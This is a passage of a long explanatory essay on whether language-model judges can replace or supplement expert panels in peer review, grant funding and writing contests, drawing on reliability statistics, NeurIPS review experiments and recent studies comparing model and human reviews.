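# Model scores and expert panels: when a language model can stand in for collective human judgment of quality

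## What an expert panel's score measures, and how a model produces one

Conferences, journals, research funders and writing contests commonly use expert panels to choose work. Several qualified people judge the same items, separately or together, and the items they rate best are selected. Since about 2023, there has been a cheap alternative called an LLM judge. This is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that reads a piece of work and returns a model score, which can be a number, a rank or a choice. Some people want the model to replace the panel, some want to add it to the panel, and some want to leave the judgment to people. All of them need to know what a panel's score measures.

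An editor with 1,000 submissions and 50 places would usually send each submission to three qualified readers, average their scores, rank the averages and debate the cases near the cutoff. *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a trial at the Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, where panel members spent an average of 38.6 minutes reviewing one short proposal. At that pace, three readings of 1,000 submissions take about 1,900 hours. An LLM judge given the same files and a page of instructions would score each submission for a few cents or dollars.

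The editor would then have two ranked lists that differ on many of the 50. A second panel would also have disagreed with the first, and by more than most people expect, so not every difference between the lists is a mistake by the model.

### Four things a panel can deliver

If three readers give a short story 9, 5 and 4 out of ten, a typical member's score is about 5. The panel mean, the average of the separate scores, is 6, so the story passes if the pass mark is 6. It would lose a majority vote two to one. If the readers then discuss the story, they might settle on 8 because the one who gave it a 9 points out a structure that the others missed, or on 2 because another recognises the plot from a published novel. Either result is a consensus, a judgment that the members share or would jointly accept after discussion, and it can't be calculated from their original scores.

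The mean of a panel's separate scores is often a decent estimate of its consensus. Pina, Buljan and colleagues (2021), in *A retrospective analysis of the peer review*, looked at more than 75,000 proposals for the European Union's Marie Curie research grants. Typically three reviewers score each proposal separately and then meet to agree on a score out of 100. The agreed score is usually not the average, but it fell within two points of the average for 50.1% of proposals and within ten points for 95.9%. Whether that is close enough depends on how many grants are available. Scores for the individual fellowships averaged about 80, and in the later years only about 15% of applicants won one, so a few points could decide whether an applicant was funded.

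*Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that discussion moves 10–13% of proposals across the funding line. If a funder supports one proposal in five, and equal numbers move up and down across the line, even the low estimate of 10% would replace a quarter of the funded list.

Discussion can bring a panel to consensus without making its score more reliable than the mean of the members' individual scores. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier studies in which two groups discussed the same submission in parallel. Discussion raised agreement within each group, but agreement between the groups did not improve and often fell. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies of larger grant panels that found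 the same pattern, with members ending up closer together but the final score no more reliable. Discussion is still worth holding because it can catch the plagiarised plot, but agreement within one group is weak evidence that another group would have reached the same judgment.

A model may match one of these four outputs but not another. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) compared GPT judges with 36 human raters on how coherent a piece of text was. The GPT-5 judge tracked the group's average ranking better than 29 of the 36 individuals did. Its "rater equivalence" was about two, meaning that it tracked the rest of the group about as well as the average of two randomly chosen people would. A panel of three would do better than the model. The comparison used an average of individual ratings, so it doesn't show what those people would have concluded together.

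### Shared signal, taste and chance

It may seem odd that a judge can be closer to the group than most of the group's own members. A simple model of a single score explains it:

score = shared signal + personal taste + chance

An individual's score combines a shared signal, personal taste and chance. The shared signal is what the members' scores have in common. Personal taste is the part particular to one reader that would recur if they scored the same submission next month, such as a weakness for historical fiction or a habit of marking hard. Chance covers everything else, such as a tired afternoon or a terrible story read just before this one. Averaging keeps the shared signal and cancels much of the other two, so a judge with few quirks of its own can score closer to the average than most people do.

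In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence fitted a model of this kind to about 6,000 reviewer scores from the 2014 edition of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference whose programme they had chaired. After they removed each reviewer's general leniency or harshness, the remaining variance split almost evenly between a part that reviewers shared (1.28) and a part particular to one reviewer (1.27). The second part includes both taste and chance, and to separate them, the same reviewer would have to score the same paper twice without remembering the first time.

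Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that would reappear with a fresh set of raters. For a single rater, call it *r*: the variance of the shared signal divided by the total variance. When *k* raters judge independently, averaging leaves the shared variance alone and divides the rest by *k*. The reliability of the mean is therefore *r* / (*r* + (1 − *r*)/*k*), which rearranges to

*k·r* / (1 + (*k* − 1)·*r*)

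This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published separately in 1910. With *r* = 0.2, three raters give 0.6/1.4, or about 0.43, and 32 raters give 6.4/7.2, or about 0.89.

A single-rater reliability of 0.2 is realistic for hard judgments. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a literature review, lists values of 0.19 for the sciences, 0.21 for the humanities and social sciences and 0.23 for medical research, though it also mentions two studies with much higher agreement. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants* (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) reports 0.26 across 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. Reliability is higher for some easier tasks. *PainterBench* (2026) takes a figure of 0.39 from a large collection of drawings that people had rated for creativity, where the mean of eight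 ratings per drawing has a reliability of 0.84.

Editors care about which items get selected, and Bartoš and Martinková (2022), in *Assessing quality of selection procedures*, showed how to relate reliability to that outcome. If scores follow a bell curve, the number of truly best items selected can be calculated from the reliability of the mean and the share of items selected. The table applies their method to the editor's task at *r* = 0.2, with reading time based on the Volkswagen panel's pace.

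| Raters per submission | Reliability of the mean | Best 50 that make the 50 places | Hours of reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | about 11 | about 640 |
| 3 | 0.43 | about 18 | about 1,900 |
| 12 | 0.75 | about 29 | about 7,700 |
| 32 | 0.89 | about 36 | about 20,600 |

Three raters miss about 32 of the best 50, but they still do much better than picking at random, which would catch two or three. Few editors can afford the panel in the bottom row, which is much of the reason a cheap judge is appealing.

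The formula applies to mean ratings. Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, knew of no comparable formula for majority votes. They had two new groups rate the similarity of 353 word pairs, with 13 ratings per pair in each group. Reliability between the groups rose from 0.574 for single ratings to 0.940 for means of 13 ratings, and the formula closely predicted the curve from only two ratings per pair. The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent, which becomes doubtful when the raters are several language models.

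"Best" in the table means only best by the panel's shared signal. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that both choose papers by counting the references. The committees would agree with each other and still be wrong about quality. Cortes and Lawrence also compared reviewers' quality scores for papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2014 with the papers' citations seven years later, and found no significant correlation (0.05). They found a weak correlation (0.22) among the rejected papers they could trace, so the reviewers seem to have been better at spotting weak papers than at ranking strong ones. Citations are a rough measure of quality, but no other available measure is obviously better.

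### How noisy real panels are

NeurIPS has twice tested its own panels. In 2014 the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 43 of the 166 papers that finished the process. The disagreement was greater among accepted papers, because most of the agreement was about what to reject. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

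The sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimated that a second committee would also accept between 38% and 64% of accepted papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports on a much larger repeat in 2021, in which 882 papers went to two committees, neither of which knew about the experiment. The committees disagreed on 23% of the papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with 49.5% in 2014. If both committees had accepted papers at random, at the same rate, the figure would have been about 77%, so the reviewers were responding to something in the papers. Even so, on 24 papers each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions.

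Panels agree even less when they choose fewer papers. The 2021 committees picked 29 and 25 of the shared papers for talks or special mention, and only 3 papers were on both lists. (Those choices also weigh how interesting a paper is to a broad audience, which may be more a matter of taste than quality is.) An editor who can accept 5% of submissions is much closer to that situation than a conference that accepts a quarter. At *r* = 0.2, two panels of three would share only about 10 of their 50 choices. Overlap was similarly low in the Volkswagen trial, where the foundation received 140 proposals and ran two selections side by side. In one, staff removed about half and a panel chose from the remaining 70. In the other, the applicants themselves scored all 140. The panel recommended 11 proposals and the applicants recommended 10, with three on both lists. Staff had removed only one of the applicants'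 ten, so the cut explains little of the disagreement.

The NeurIPS data also provide a check on the single-rater figure. In 2021 the two committees' average initial scores correlated at 0.575. Running the Spearman-Brown formula backwards, with three reviewers per committee, gives a single-rater *r* of about 0.31. The 2014 correlation of 0.55 gives about 0.29. Both are well below the one-half that Cortes and Lawrence got from their fitted model. Under that model, two committees of three should have correlated at about 0.75. The gap may exist because reviewers on the same committee had influenced one another, which would make their scores more alike than independent scores.

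Agreement is no higher in other fields. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Average inter-rater agreement was 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a measure closer to *r*, the average was 0.34, or 0.23 with a method that gives large studies more weight. Studies with more manuscripts tended to report lower agreement, so 0.23 may be the safer figure.

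Disagreement among raters limits what we can learn by comparing a model with a panel. At *r* = 0.2, a judge that read the shared signal perfectly would correlate at only about 0.65 with the mean of three raters, because the rest of that mean reflects individual taste and chance. A low correlation can therefore come from noise in the panel's scores. High agreement can also mislead. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) cite both NeurIPS experiments when they call agreement with human verdicts a fragile benchmark, and add that two reviews can reach the same recommendation while naming entirely different problems. Statistical tests for whether a model can replace a rater have to allow for the noise in human scores.

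### How an LLM judge works

The editor sets up an LLM judge by writing a prompt that contains the submission, the rubric (the criteria and what each score means) and the required answer format. The rubric can be the same one that human readers get. At NeurIPS in 2014, for instance, a 6 out of 10 meant "Marginally above the acceptance threshold". The model then generates its answer as tokens (words or pieces of words), one of which is the score.

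The editor can also skip the written answer and look at the probabilities behind it. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) takes the model's probability for each permitted rating at the point where the score would appear, then rescales these probabilities so that they add up to one. The result might be 20% on a 6, 50% on a 7 and 30% on an 8. The average, 7.1, gives a finer ranking than a bare 7. The percentages show how the model's probability is spread across the ratings. Finding out whether the members of a panel would divide in a similar way requires actual human ratings, and *Human-Residual Steering* sets up that comparison.

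Scoring 1,000 submissions one at a time takes 1,000 calls to the model, but whole-number scores are coarse, and several hundred submissions can get the same score. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on 5,000 prompts with chatbot answers, for which GPT-4's preferred answer was already on record. On a five-point scale, counting ties as failures, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer higher 50.1% of the time and InternLM2.5 20B did so 16.9% of the time.

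Pairwise comparison avoids ties by showing the model two submissions and asking which is better. A set of 1,000 submissions has 499,500 possible pairs, so in practice an editor would compare a sample of them, or only those near the cutoff. Model judges also tend to favour an item because of its position in the prompt. In 2023, GPT-4 picked the same winner in both orders only about two-thirds of the time. Models have improved a great deal since then, but it is still worth taking the usual precaution of running each pair in both orders and counting a win only when the same submission wins twice.

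**Repeated runs.** A model can score the same file differently on different runs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* had its judges rate each answer ten times, and at least one rating in five differed from that judge's most common score. Averaging several runs is an easy way to reduce this variation, but in terms of the score model it removes only chance. A model that favors ornate prose will favor it on every run, so 32 runs of one model are not equivalent to the 32 raters in the table. Repeated runs do help separate chance from the model's consistent preferences, which is hard to do with a human reader.

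Everything so far assumes an off-the-shelf model that gets its standards from the prompt. A model can also be fine-tuned, which means training it further on past examples with known outcomes. Gong, Li and Zhou compared the two approaches in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026). They turned published management articles into short pitches without methods or results, and asked judges which of four journal tiers each had come from. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. Eleven leading models of March 2026, prompted with instructions drawn from experts and run eight times per pitch, averaged 31.1%. A majority vote of journal editors and editorial board members was right 41.6% of the time, excluding ties. Qwen3-4B, a small model, reached 59.2% after fine-tuning on 4,479 other pitches labelled with their journal tier.

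The comparison behind this striking result favoured the fine-tuned model. The answer key was journal tier, which Gong and colleagues treat as a proxy for quality. The model had trained on thousands of examples labelled by tier, while the editors worked from a four-tier rubric and their own experience. Still, the experiment shows that a model can learn from past decisions a standard that written instructions failed to convey. The prompted models also tended to place too many verdicts in the middle tiers. This central compression, in which very high and very low scores move towards the middle, is a particular problem for an editor who needs to tell the top 5% from the next 5%.

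An editor can ask a model "How good is this story?" or "What average score would our five judges give this story?" The first question asks for the model's own judgment, and the second asks it to predict the panel's. People can tell the two apart. In the Volkswagen trial, reviewers scored each proposal and also predicted the average score that all the reviewers would give. Among panel members, the scores and predictions had similar means on the nine-point scale (5.91 and 5.71), but the predictions varied less (a standard deviation of 1.55 against 1.77), as one would expect if reviewers set aside some of their own enthusiasm when guessing what others will think.

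A model's answer to the first question is its own opinion, which may be useful even where it differs from the panel's. Its answer to the second is a forecast, which the editor can check against past panels. A model fine-tuned on past decisions is also forecasting, however the prompt is worded. The prompt has to specify whether the forecast is of the judges' average, their vote or their consensus, because a forecast of one does not provide the others. An editor who wants to know what the judges would decide after an hour's discussion has to ask for that, and check the answers against decisions that panels reached in the same way.

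## The case for letting model scores replace the panel

The simplest way for an editor to use model scores is to rank all 1,000 submissions by them, take the top 50 and never convene a panel. People who favour this usually start by arguing that panels are noisy. Three readers per submission find only about 18 of the best 50, so a model that finds 20 is an improvement even if it isn't a brilliant judge.

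### What the argument claims

Panels are also slow and increasingly hard to staff. Verma's *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (2026) reports that AAAI, a large artificial intelligence conference, received nearly 29,000 submissions for its 2026 meeting, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. Almost none of these reviewers get paid. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that ICLR, another large conference in the field, needed 18,054 reviewers to write 76,139 reviews of its 2026 submissions in about two weeks, and that an AI detector classified about 21% of the reviews as fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but if that figure is roughly right, the organisers were already relying on model judgments without having chosen the model or seen the prompt.

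People can usually recognise good work that they could never have produced. The pseudonymous blogger philosophybear applies this to models in *I’ve Solved Content Discovery! Conditions May Apply*, suggesting that a model that writes dull essays may still be good at spotting the essays people will love. This answers the objection that software that can't write a decent story shouldn't judge one. But human readers also find judging easier than writing, so this is no reason to think a model judges better than a panel.

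Finn makes a related point about cost in *Scaling Curation with LLM Comparisons*. (Finn's company sells the cheap bulk access to models that the method needs.) Voting sites such as Hacker News depend on a crowd, and a good newsletter depends on one person with taste and a lot of time. Many subjects have neither, and a model can fill the gap cheaply because a verdict is only a word or two long. Finn's system ranks a new article by comparing it with one near the middle of the list, then with one near the middle of whichever half it belongs in, and so on. Ranking 1,000 submissions this way would take fewer than 10,000 comparisons, instead of the 499,500 needed to compare every pair. However, if an early verdict wrongly puts a good article in the bottom half, later comparisons can't move it back.

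A model is also more consistent than a panel. If an editor splits submissions among 60 readers, three to a story, each story's fate depends partly on which three it gets. A model applies the same habits to every story, so if it marks harshly, the ranking doesn't change. Its other tastes can still affect the ranking, because a model that dislikes experimental work will push all of it down. The standard also depends on which model the editor picks. philosophybear had entered the contest described below with a review of a living friend's soul. Claude Opus, the larger of two Anthropic models, ranked the essay just inside the top third, while Claude Haiku, the smaller one, put it near the bottom quarter.

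Philosophybear seems to care most that a model will read anyone's work. A good essay by someone with 37 subscribers will probably go unread, because readers find essays through other readers. On sites that rank posts by votes, a few early votes can decide whether anyone else looks. A model that reads every submission avoids this problem if the editor removes the authors' names, because researchers have found that models, like people, can favour authors for their institution, seniority or fame.

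philosophybear doesn't recommend full replacement, and warns repeatedly against making a model the only route to readers. The models' errors aren't random, so the same kinds of writing would lose out every time, and the popular taste that they predict is sometimes bad.

### Essays that readers had already rated

In June 2026 philosophybear tested the idea on a contest Scott Alexander held on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Entrants reviewed anything other than a book, and the blog's readers rated the entries. The test used 57 essays under 8,000 words: five finalists, two honourable mentions, 30 others from the top 50, and 20 picked at random from the rest. It included no winners, because each was either too long or later withdrawn by its author.

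Haiku and Opus each scored the essays in pairs. Each essay faced ten different rivals, appearing first in five matches and second in five. In each match the model gave both essays a score from 0 to 10, with 5 for a typical, competent entry. An essay's result from each model was its average score over the ten matches, and philosophybear then averaged the two models' results. Two earlier designs failed. Asking only which essay was better threw away too much information and gave the first essay too much of an advantage. Scoring essays one at a time left the model without a standard, since a 6 could mean a 6 among school essays or among the best ever written. Scoring in pairs gives the model a comparison and keeps the finer information in the scores. Running both models costs about 50 cents an essay, or $500 for the editor's 1,000 submissions, and Haiku alone costs 5 to 10 cents an essay.

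The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the readers' ratings, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Four of the five finalists were in the models' top five. Picking five essays at random would do that well about once in 16,000 tries, so the scores clearly reflected something that readers like. The models ranked the other finalist, an essay about phase I clinical trials, 19th. philosophybear guesses that it did well with readers because many of them have a medical background, which the models' scores had no reason to reflect.

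With 57 essays, the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.62 to 0.85 for the true correlation. The actual uncertainty is a little wider, because philosophybear knew only the broad band, not the exact rank, for 27 of the essays, including the five finalists.

An extraction bug damaged some of the essay files used in the first analysis. The results were reasonably good, and philosophybear was about to publish them when, as a joke, the blogger asked Opus to defend its low score for a review of *The Zone of Interest*. Opus opened the file and found four essays stuck together. A search turned up 14 damaged files, five of which were only cut short. Excluding all 14 gave a much higher correlation for the remaining 43 essays. philosophybear then repaired and reran the damaged files, added two eligible essays that the original search for essays had missed, and dropped two more that turned out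 to be damaged, which left 57.

Damaged files should mostly add noise, so fixing them should raise the correlation, and it did. It is a little worrying that the bug was found because a score looked wrong, because checking for mistakes only where the model and the readers disagree tends to increase their agreement. Here the search covered all the files, which is the right remedy, though philosophybear isn't confident of having found every bad one.

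philosophybear also chose part of the method after seeing the first results. The blogger added Opus after Haiku did well, and found that averaging the two raised the correlation a lot, but did not fit weights for the two models, to avoid tuning the result further. The contest was already over, so its results could have been in the models' training data. philosophybear thinks this is unlikely to explain the result and plans to repeat the test on a contest whose scores aren't out yet, which would address both concerns.

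The readers' ratings also contain noise, and philosophybear's post corrects for it to get a "true" correlation of about 0.80. The post assumes 32 raters per essay and a single-rater reliability of 0.5. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the mean of 32 such ratings has a reliability of 16/16.5, or 0.97. The standard correction divides the observed correlation, 0.76, by the square root of that reliability, 0.985, which gives 0.77 rather than 0.80.

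A correction to 0.80 would make sense if the single-rater reliability were about 0.22, which is close to the figures for grant and journal reviewers. philosophybear also suspects that 0.5 is too high. Nobody has published the reliability of the contest's ratings, so the models could be doing better or worse than a panel of three readers. If the reliability is 0.2, a correlation of 0.76 is about what the mean of seven readers would achieve against the other readers' ratings, but if it is 0.5, one or two readers would achieve the same. The original vote tallies, which philosophybear hopes to get from Alexander, could settle the question.

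All of this concerns readers who chose to read and rate the essays, and who sometimes get friends to vote for them. Opus came even closer to the readers' votes in a variant where it had to predict them. philosophybear says that "quality" here means what people widely regard as good. That may be the right target for a magazine that wants to please its subscribers. But a prize jury or a research funder needs experts to notice, for example, that an argument is wrong or that someone made it 20 years ago, and the contest doesn't test whether the models can do that.

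### Where research was published

The management test by Gong and colleagues included experts. A group of 48 editors and editorial board members and a second group of 174 junior researchers rated its 120 pitches, 30 from each journal tier.

| Who judged | Ratings per pitch | Correct tier |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 25% |
| Eleven leading models, prompted (average) | 8 runs per model | 31.1% |
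| Junior researchers, individually | 1 | 31.7% |
| Expert gatekeepers, individually | 1 | 36.2% |
| Junior researchers, majority vote | about 21 | 40.8% |
| Expert gatekeepers, majority vote | about 3 | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 1 run | 59.2% |

The fine-tuned model took about an hour to train on one graphics processor, and scoring 1,000 pitches with it costs about a cent. Gong and colleagues repeated the training in seven other social sciences, where the best models' results ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology, though only management had human raters for comparison.

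Three experts per pitch is a small panel. With four possible tiers, they can easily choose three different ones, and 31 of the 120 pitches ended in a tie. Leaving out the ties probably made the experts look better, because ties are more likely on hard pitches and the fine-tuned model had to judge all 120.

The junior researchers' votes suggest how much a larger expert panel would have helped. When Gong and colleagues drew groups of juniors as small as the expert panels, the groups' majority votes were right 36.1% of the time, compared with 40.8% when all 21 or so ratings per pitch were used. If experts gained as much from extra votes, they would reach about 46%, still well short of 59.2%. The editor planned to pay for three readers, so the small panel is a fair stand-in for real ones, even if its accuracy understates what experts know.

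A bigger problem is that the test required the exact tier. The experts agreed with one another on the exact tier barely more than they would by chance (0.047, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement rose to 0.307 on a measure that gives credit for near misses. Gong and colleagues conclude that the experts shared a rough sense of which pitches were better but drew the lines between tiers in different places.

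The prompted models had a similar problem. Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier, and six of the 11 models never used the lowest tier. The models did much better when Gong and colleagues showed them two pitches and asked for the better one. Without fine-tuning, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 77.3% of 300 pairs and GPT-5.2 on 78.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. Fine-tuning raised an older model, GPT-4.1, from 76.0% to 84.3%, so it still helps, but by about six to eight points instead of 28. An editor choosing 50 submissions needs a ranking but doesn't need labels, so an ordinary prompted model is a much better candidate than 31.1% suggests. The experts rated pitches one at a time, so nobody knows whether they would have beaten the models at ranking.

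One objection is that the fine-tuned model learned where the field publishes ideas rather than which ideas are good. Gong and colleagues partly accept this and warn that such a model may inherit the field's known preference for incremental work and established approaches.

Their reply is probably the best argument for replacement in the study. Each editorial decision is noisy, but a journal's place in the hierarchy reflects thousands of decisions by different people, so most of the effects of individual taste and chance should average out. A model trained on those outcomes learns from far more reviewers than any editor could recruit, which makes a panel of three a poor alternative if the aim is to reproduce the field's shared judgment.

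It is less clear that the model learned judgment rather than cues that correlate with the journals, such as fashionable topics or a certain way of framing a contribution. Gong and colleagues argue that if surface cues were enough, the same models would have done better before fine-tuning, when they were close to chance. But before fine-tuning, a model may not know which cues go with which tier, and fine-tuning would be a very good way to teach it.

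Their test with shortened pitches is more informative. They cut the pitches to brief statements of the idea, removing most of the theoretical framing. GPT-4.1 held up fairly well, falling from 55.0% to 49.2%, which still beats the expert vote. The smaller GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, so most of what it had learned depended on the framing. Qwen3-4B, the best model in the table, is also small, and its 59.2% may depend on framing too.

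Framing matters here because the pitches came from published articles. Editors and reviewers at leading management journals usually make authors rewrite the introduction before publication, often more than once, so some of the polish in a top-tier pitch may result from the journal's decision to publish it. The editor's 1,000 submissions haven't been through those revisions. Most of them will also be rejected, and the test contained no rejected work.

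Standards also change over time. Gong and colleagues trained a version of a larger model, Qwen3-30B, on articles from 2015 to 2020 and tested it on the same recent pitches. It was right 46.7% of the time, against 58.3% for the version trained on newer articles, and it placed about 50% too many pitches in the top tier. Old verdicts therefore remain useful for some time, but someone has to keep producing new ones. If journals handed their decisions to the model, later versions would be trained on the output of earlier ones. Gong and colleagues propose using the models for triage and reject autonomous replacement of peer review.

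### Written reviews of draft papers

The most widely discussed evidence for replacement appeared in October 2026. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared model reviews with unusually good human ones. Both work at Harvard's Institute for Quantitative Social Science, which runs rapidPeer, a service that gives university faculty feedback on drafts before they submit them to a journal. Specialists in the field choose the reviewers, whom the service pays well and asks to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high.

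*AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) covers every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers with 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice. For the "matched" review, it got the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools. For the "tuned" review, it got a prompt written for the task and could search the web, which it did an average of 12.4 times per review. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the reviews without being told who wrote them. A review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it in both presentation orders.

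The table combines figures from *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, and EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). The error rates are for the matched reviews, and the other rows are for the tuned reviews.

| | Human reviews | Claude reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs won, out of 134 | 0 | 132 |
| Average score out of 10 | 6.0 | 8.7 |
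| Score for use of sources | 4.73 | 9.55 |
| Score for comments on figures and tables | 2.95 | 7.57 |
| Checked claims that the paper contradicted | 15.9% (152 of 956) | 5.5% (57 of 1,039) |
| Reviews with at least one such claim | 64.2% | 37.1% |

In the two pairs that neither side won, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order changed. Claude also won in each of the seven areas that GPT-5.5 judged separately. It won 92% of pairs for theory, framing and communication, its lowest share, and all of them for methods, weaknesses and sources. Much of the lead on sources came from web search, since Claude won only 62% of those pairs without it.

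Three former journal editors also compared reviews of ten papers without knowing who had written each review. They chose Claude's in 26 of 30 judgments. 新智元 emphasizes that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another (80%). This is weaker support for the AI judge than it appears, because a judge that always picked Claude's review would agree with the editors in the same 26 of 30 judgments, or 87%.

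The computational biologist Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, wasn't persuaded. Li's first objection is that one model judged another, and models produce similar judgments. The second is that the editors couldn't tell which review had more scientific depth without studying the papers as closely as an author or a reviewer would. According to EconoTimes, they hadn't read the papers at all. Li would rather ask authors, and cites a study in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. Finally, Li notes that nobody has tested AI reviews in an ordinary journal process, where authors have to answer every point. If a model raised 30 small issues, authors couldn't ignore them as they can when feedback is optional, and dealing with them would be miserable.

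King and Worthington expected the first complaint and ran several checks. They had Claude rewrite all 134 human reviews in an AI style without changing the points. The rewritten reviews still won no pairs, and their average score fell from 5.93 to 5.87. Claude also won all 44 pairs where the two reviews were similar in length. When Claude and GPT models took turns as reviewer and judge, the AI reviews won more than 90% of the comparisons whichever model was judging. The matched reviews scored about the same on papers from 2022 or earlier (8.2) as on papers from 2025 and 2026 (8.1), so Claude's advantage doesn't seem to come from having seen the published versions in training.

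These checks rule out a preference for AI prose and for long reviews. They don't fully answer Li's objection, because two models could also share ideas about what is worth saying. If GPT-5.5 would have made the same criticisms as Claude, it will tend to rate those criticisms as the important ones. Rewriting the human reviews keeps the human points, so it can't detect this, and swapping one model for another can't either. King and Worthington later gave GPT-5.5 the full papers to read alongside the reviews, and Dolan reports that it still preferred Claude's in at least 132 of the 134 pairs. That deals with the worry that the judge hadn't read the paper, but GPT-5.5 could still share Claude's ideas about which points matter.

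The error counts are harder to dismiss. A model split the reviews into claims and checked each against the paper, counting a claim as wrong only if the paper contained evidence against it. A typical error would be complaining that the author had run no robustness checks when the paper reported them. King and Worthington tested the checker on 258 altered claims and 258 true ones, and it flagged all of the altered claims and none of the true ones. People then rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87. In the other three, the checker had marked a correct claim of Claude's as wrong. None of Claude's 651 citations with a traceable identifier was invented.

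Paid experts told to read the whole paper made mistakes about its contents nearly three times as often as the model did. This result is surprising, and important for editors who worry that a model will make things up. But an accurate review can still miss what matters. Li describes a survey at AAAI, which added an AI review to the human ones for each of its 22,977 fully reviewed papers. Authors preferred the AI reviews in most categories, but named weak big-picture judgment as one of the reviews' main failings, along with nitpicking and wordiness. Li concludes that authors and reviewers generally don't consider AI reviews better, but the AAAI survey makes the evidence from authors look more mixed than that.

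Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects other complaints. One is that the papers were almost all quantitative, although King and Worthington say they ranged from statistics to purely qualitative work. Another is that a model chose the areas for comparison. This may affect the scores by area, where some of the widest gaps reflect completeness more than insight. Many human reviewers didn't comment on the figures at all, for example, and a checklist that includes figures lowers their scores even if the figures needed no comment. But the choice of areas is unlikely to explain 132 wins out of 132 decided pairs. Erz thinks King and Worthington did most of their checking properly and, like many of their critics, already uses models to review drafts.

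For an editor choosing 50 submissions, the trouble with the study is that rapidPeer asks its reviewers to help authors improve their drafts and tells them not to concentrate on whether a paper meets a journal's standard. In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, Turner (2026) finds the results convincing for improving drafts. Turner had earlier argued for limiting AI to quality control and now thinks this may have been too cautious, but would still leave the decision about what to publish to an editor who is accountable for it. King and Worthington's own suggestions also leave the editor in charge. In one, authors would submit their paper with an AI review and a letter explaining where they disagree with the review.

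Writing a good review and picking the best papers may well be different skills. Claude Opus 4.6, a slightly older version of the model that beat the rapidPeer reviewers, put 87% of the management pitches in a single tier. It read short pitches, not whole papers, so the two results aren't directly comparable. But a model could write the better review of every paper in a pile and still not help decide which to accept, for example if it found six serious problems in each. King and Worthington compared reviews one paper at a time and never had anyone rank the 124 papers.

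## The case for adding the model to the panel instead of replacing it

An editor who doesn't trust a model to pick the 50 submissions can still use one as an extra reader. Three people read and score each submission as before, and the editor sees the model's score or written review next to theirs. People who favour this think models and human readers notice different things. If they're right, an editor who adds a model learns something new without losing what only the human readers would have noticed.

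Organisers who have tried AI reviews tend to describe them as a supplement to human reviews. When AAAI (2025) announced the largest trial so far, it called its AI reviews an additional perspective alongside those of human experts.

### What an extra score is worth

A model can improve a panel's ranking even if it is a worse judge than the panel. Suppose a model is worth two readers, as the GPT-5 judge was when it rated the coherence of texts, and a single reader's reliability is 0.2. The model alone would find about 15 of the best 50 submissions, and three readers would find about 18. If the editor averaged all the scores and counted the model's score twice, the combination would be worth five readers and find about 22. Without the model, the same improvement would take two more readers per submission, or about 1,300 hours of reading. If the editor instead replaced two of the three readers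 with the model, the panel would find about 18, the same number as the three readers.

The case for adding the model assumes that its errors are unrelated to the readers' errors. Readers would at least need to record their scores before seeing the model's. If the model and the readers both overrate fashionable topics, adding the model will help less.

"Worth two readers" may also be too generous for research papers. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.1 and a Claude model review 60 ICLR submissions. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with the human scores, which would make a model worth less than one reader. The 0.15 is a very rough estimate because the sample was so small, and the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.4. Still, an editor should check a model against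 past panels before giving its score much weight.

The AI scores were also too high, averaging 7.3 for GPT and 6.1 for Claude, compared with 4.3 for the human reviewers. This doesn't harm a ranking if the same model scores every submission. If it scores only some, those submissions have an unfair advantage, so an editor should add the model's score to all submissions or to none.

The large trials haven't tested any of this, because their organisers left the scoring to people and used models only to write reviews or comments. So a model could affect a decision only by changing somebody's mind.

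### An AI review for every paper at AAAI

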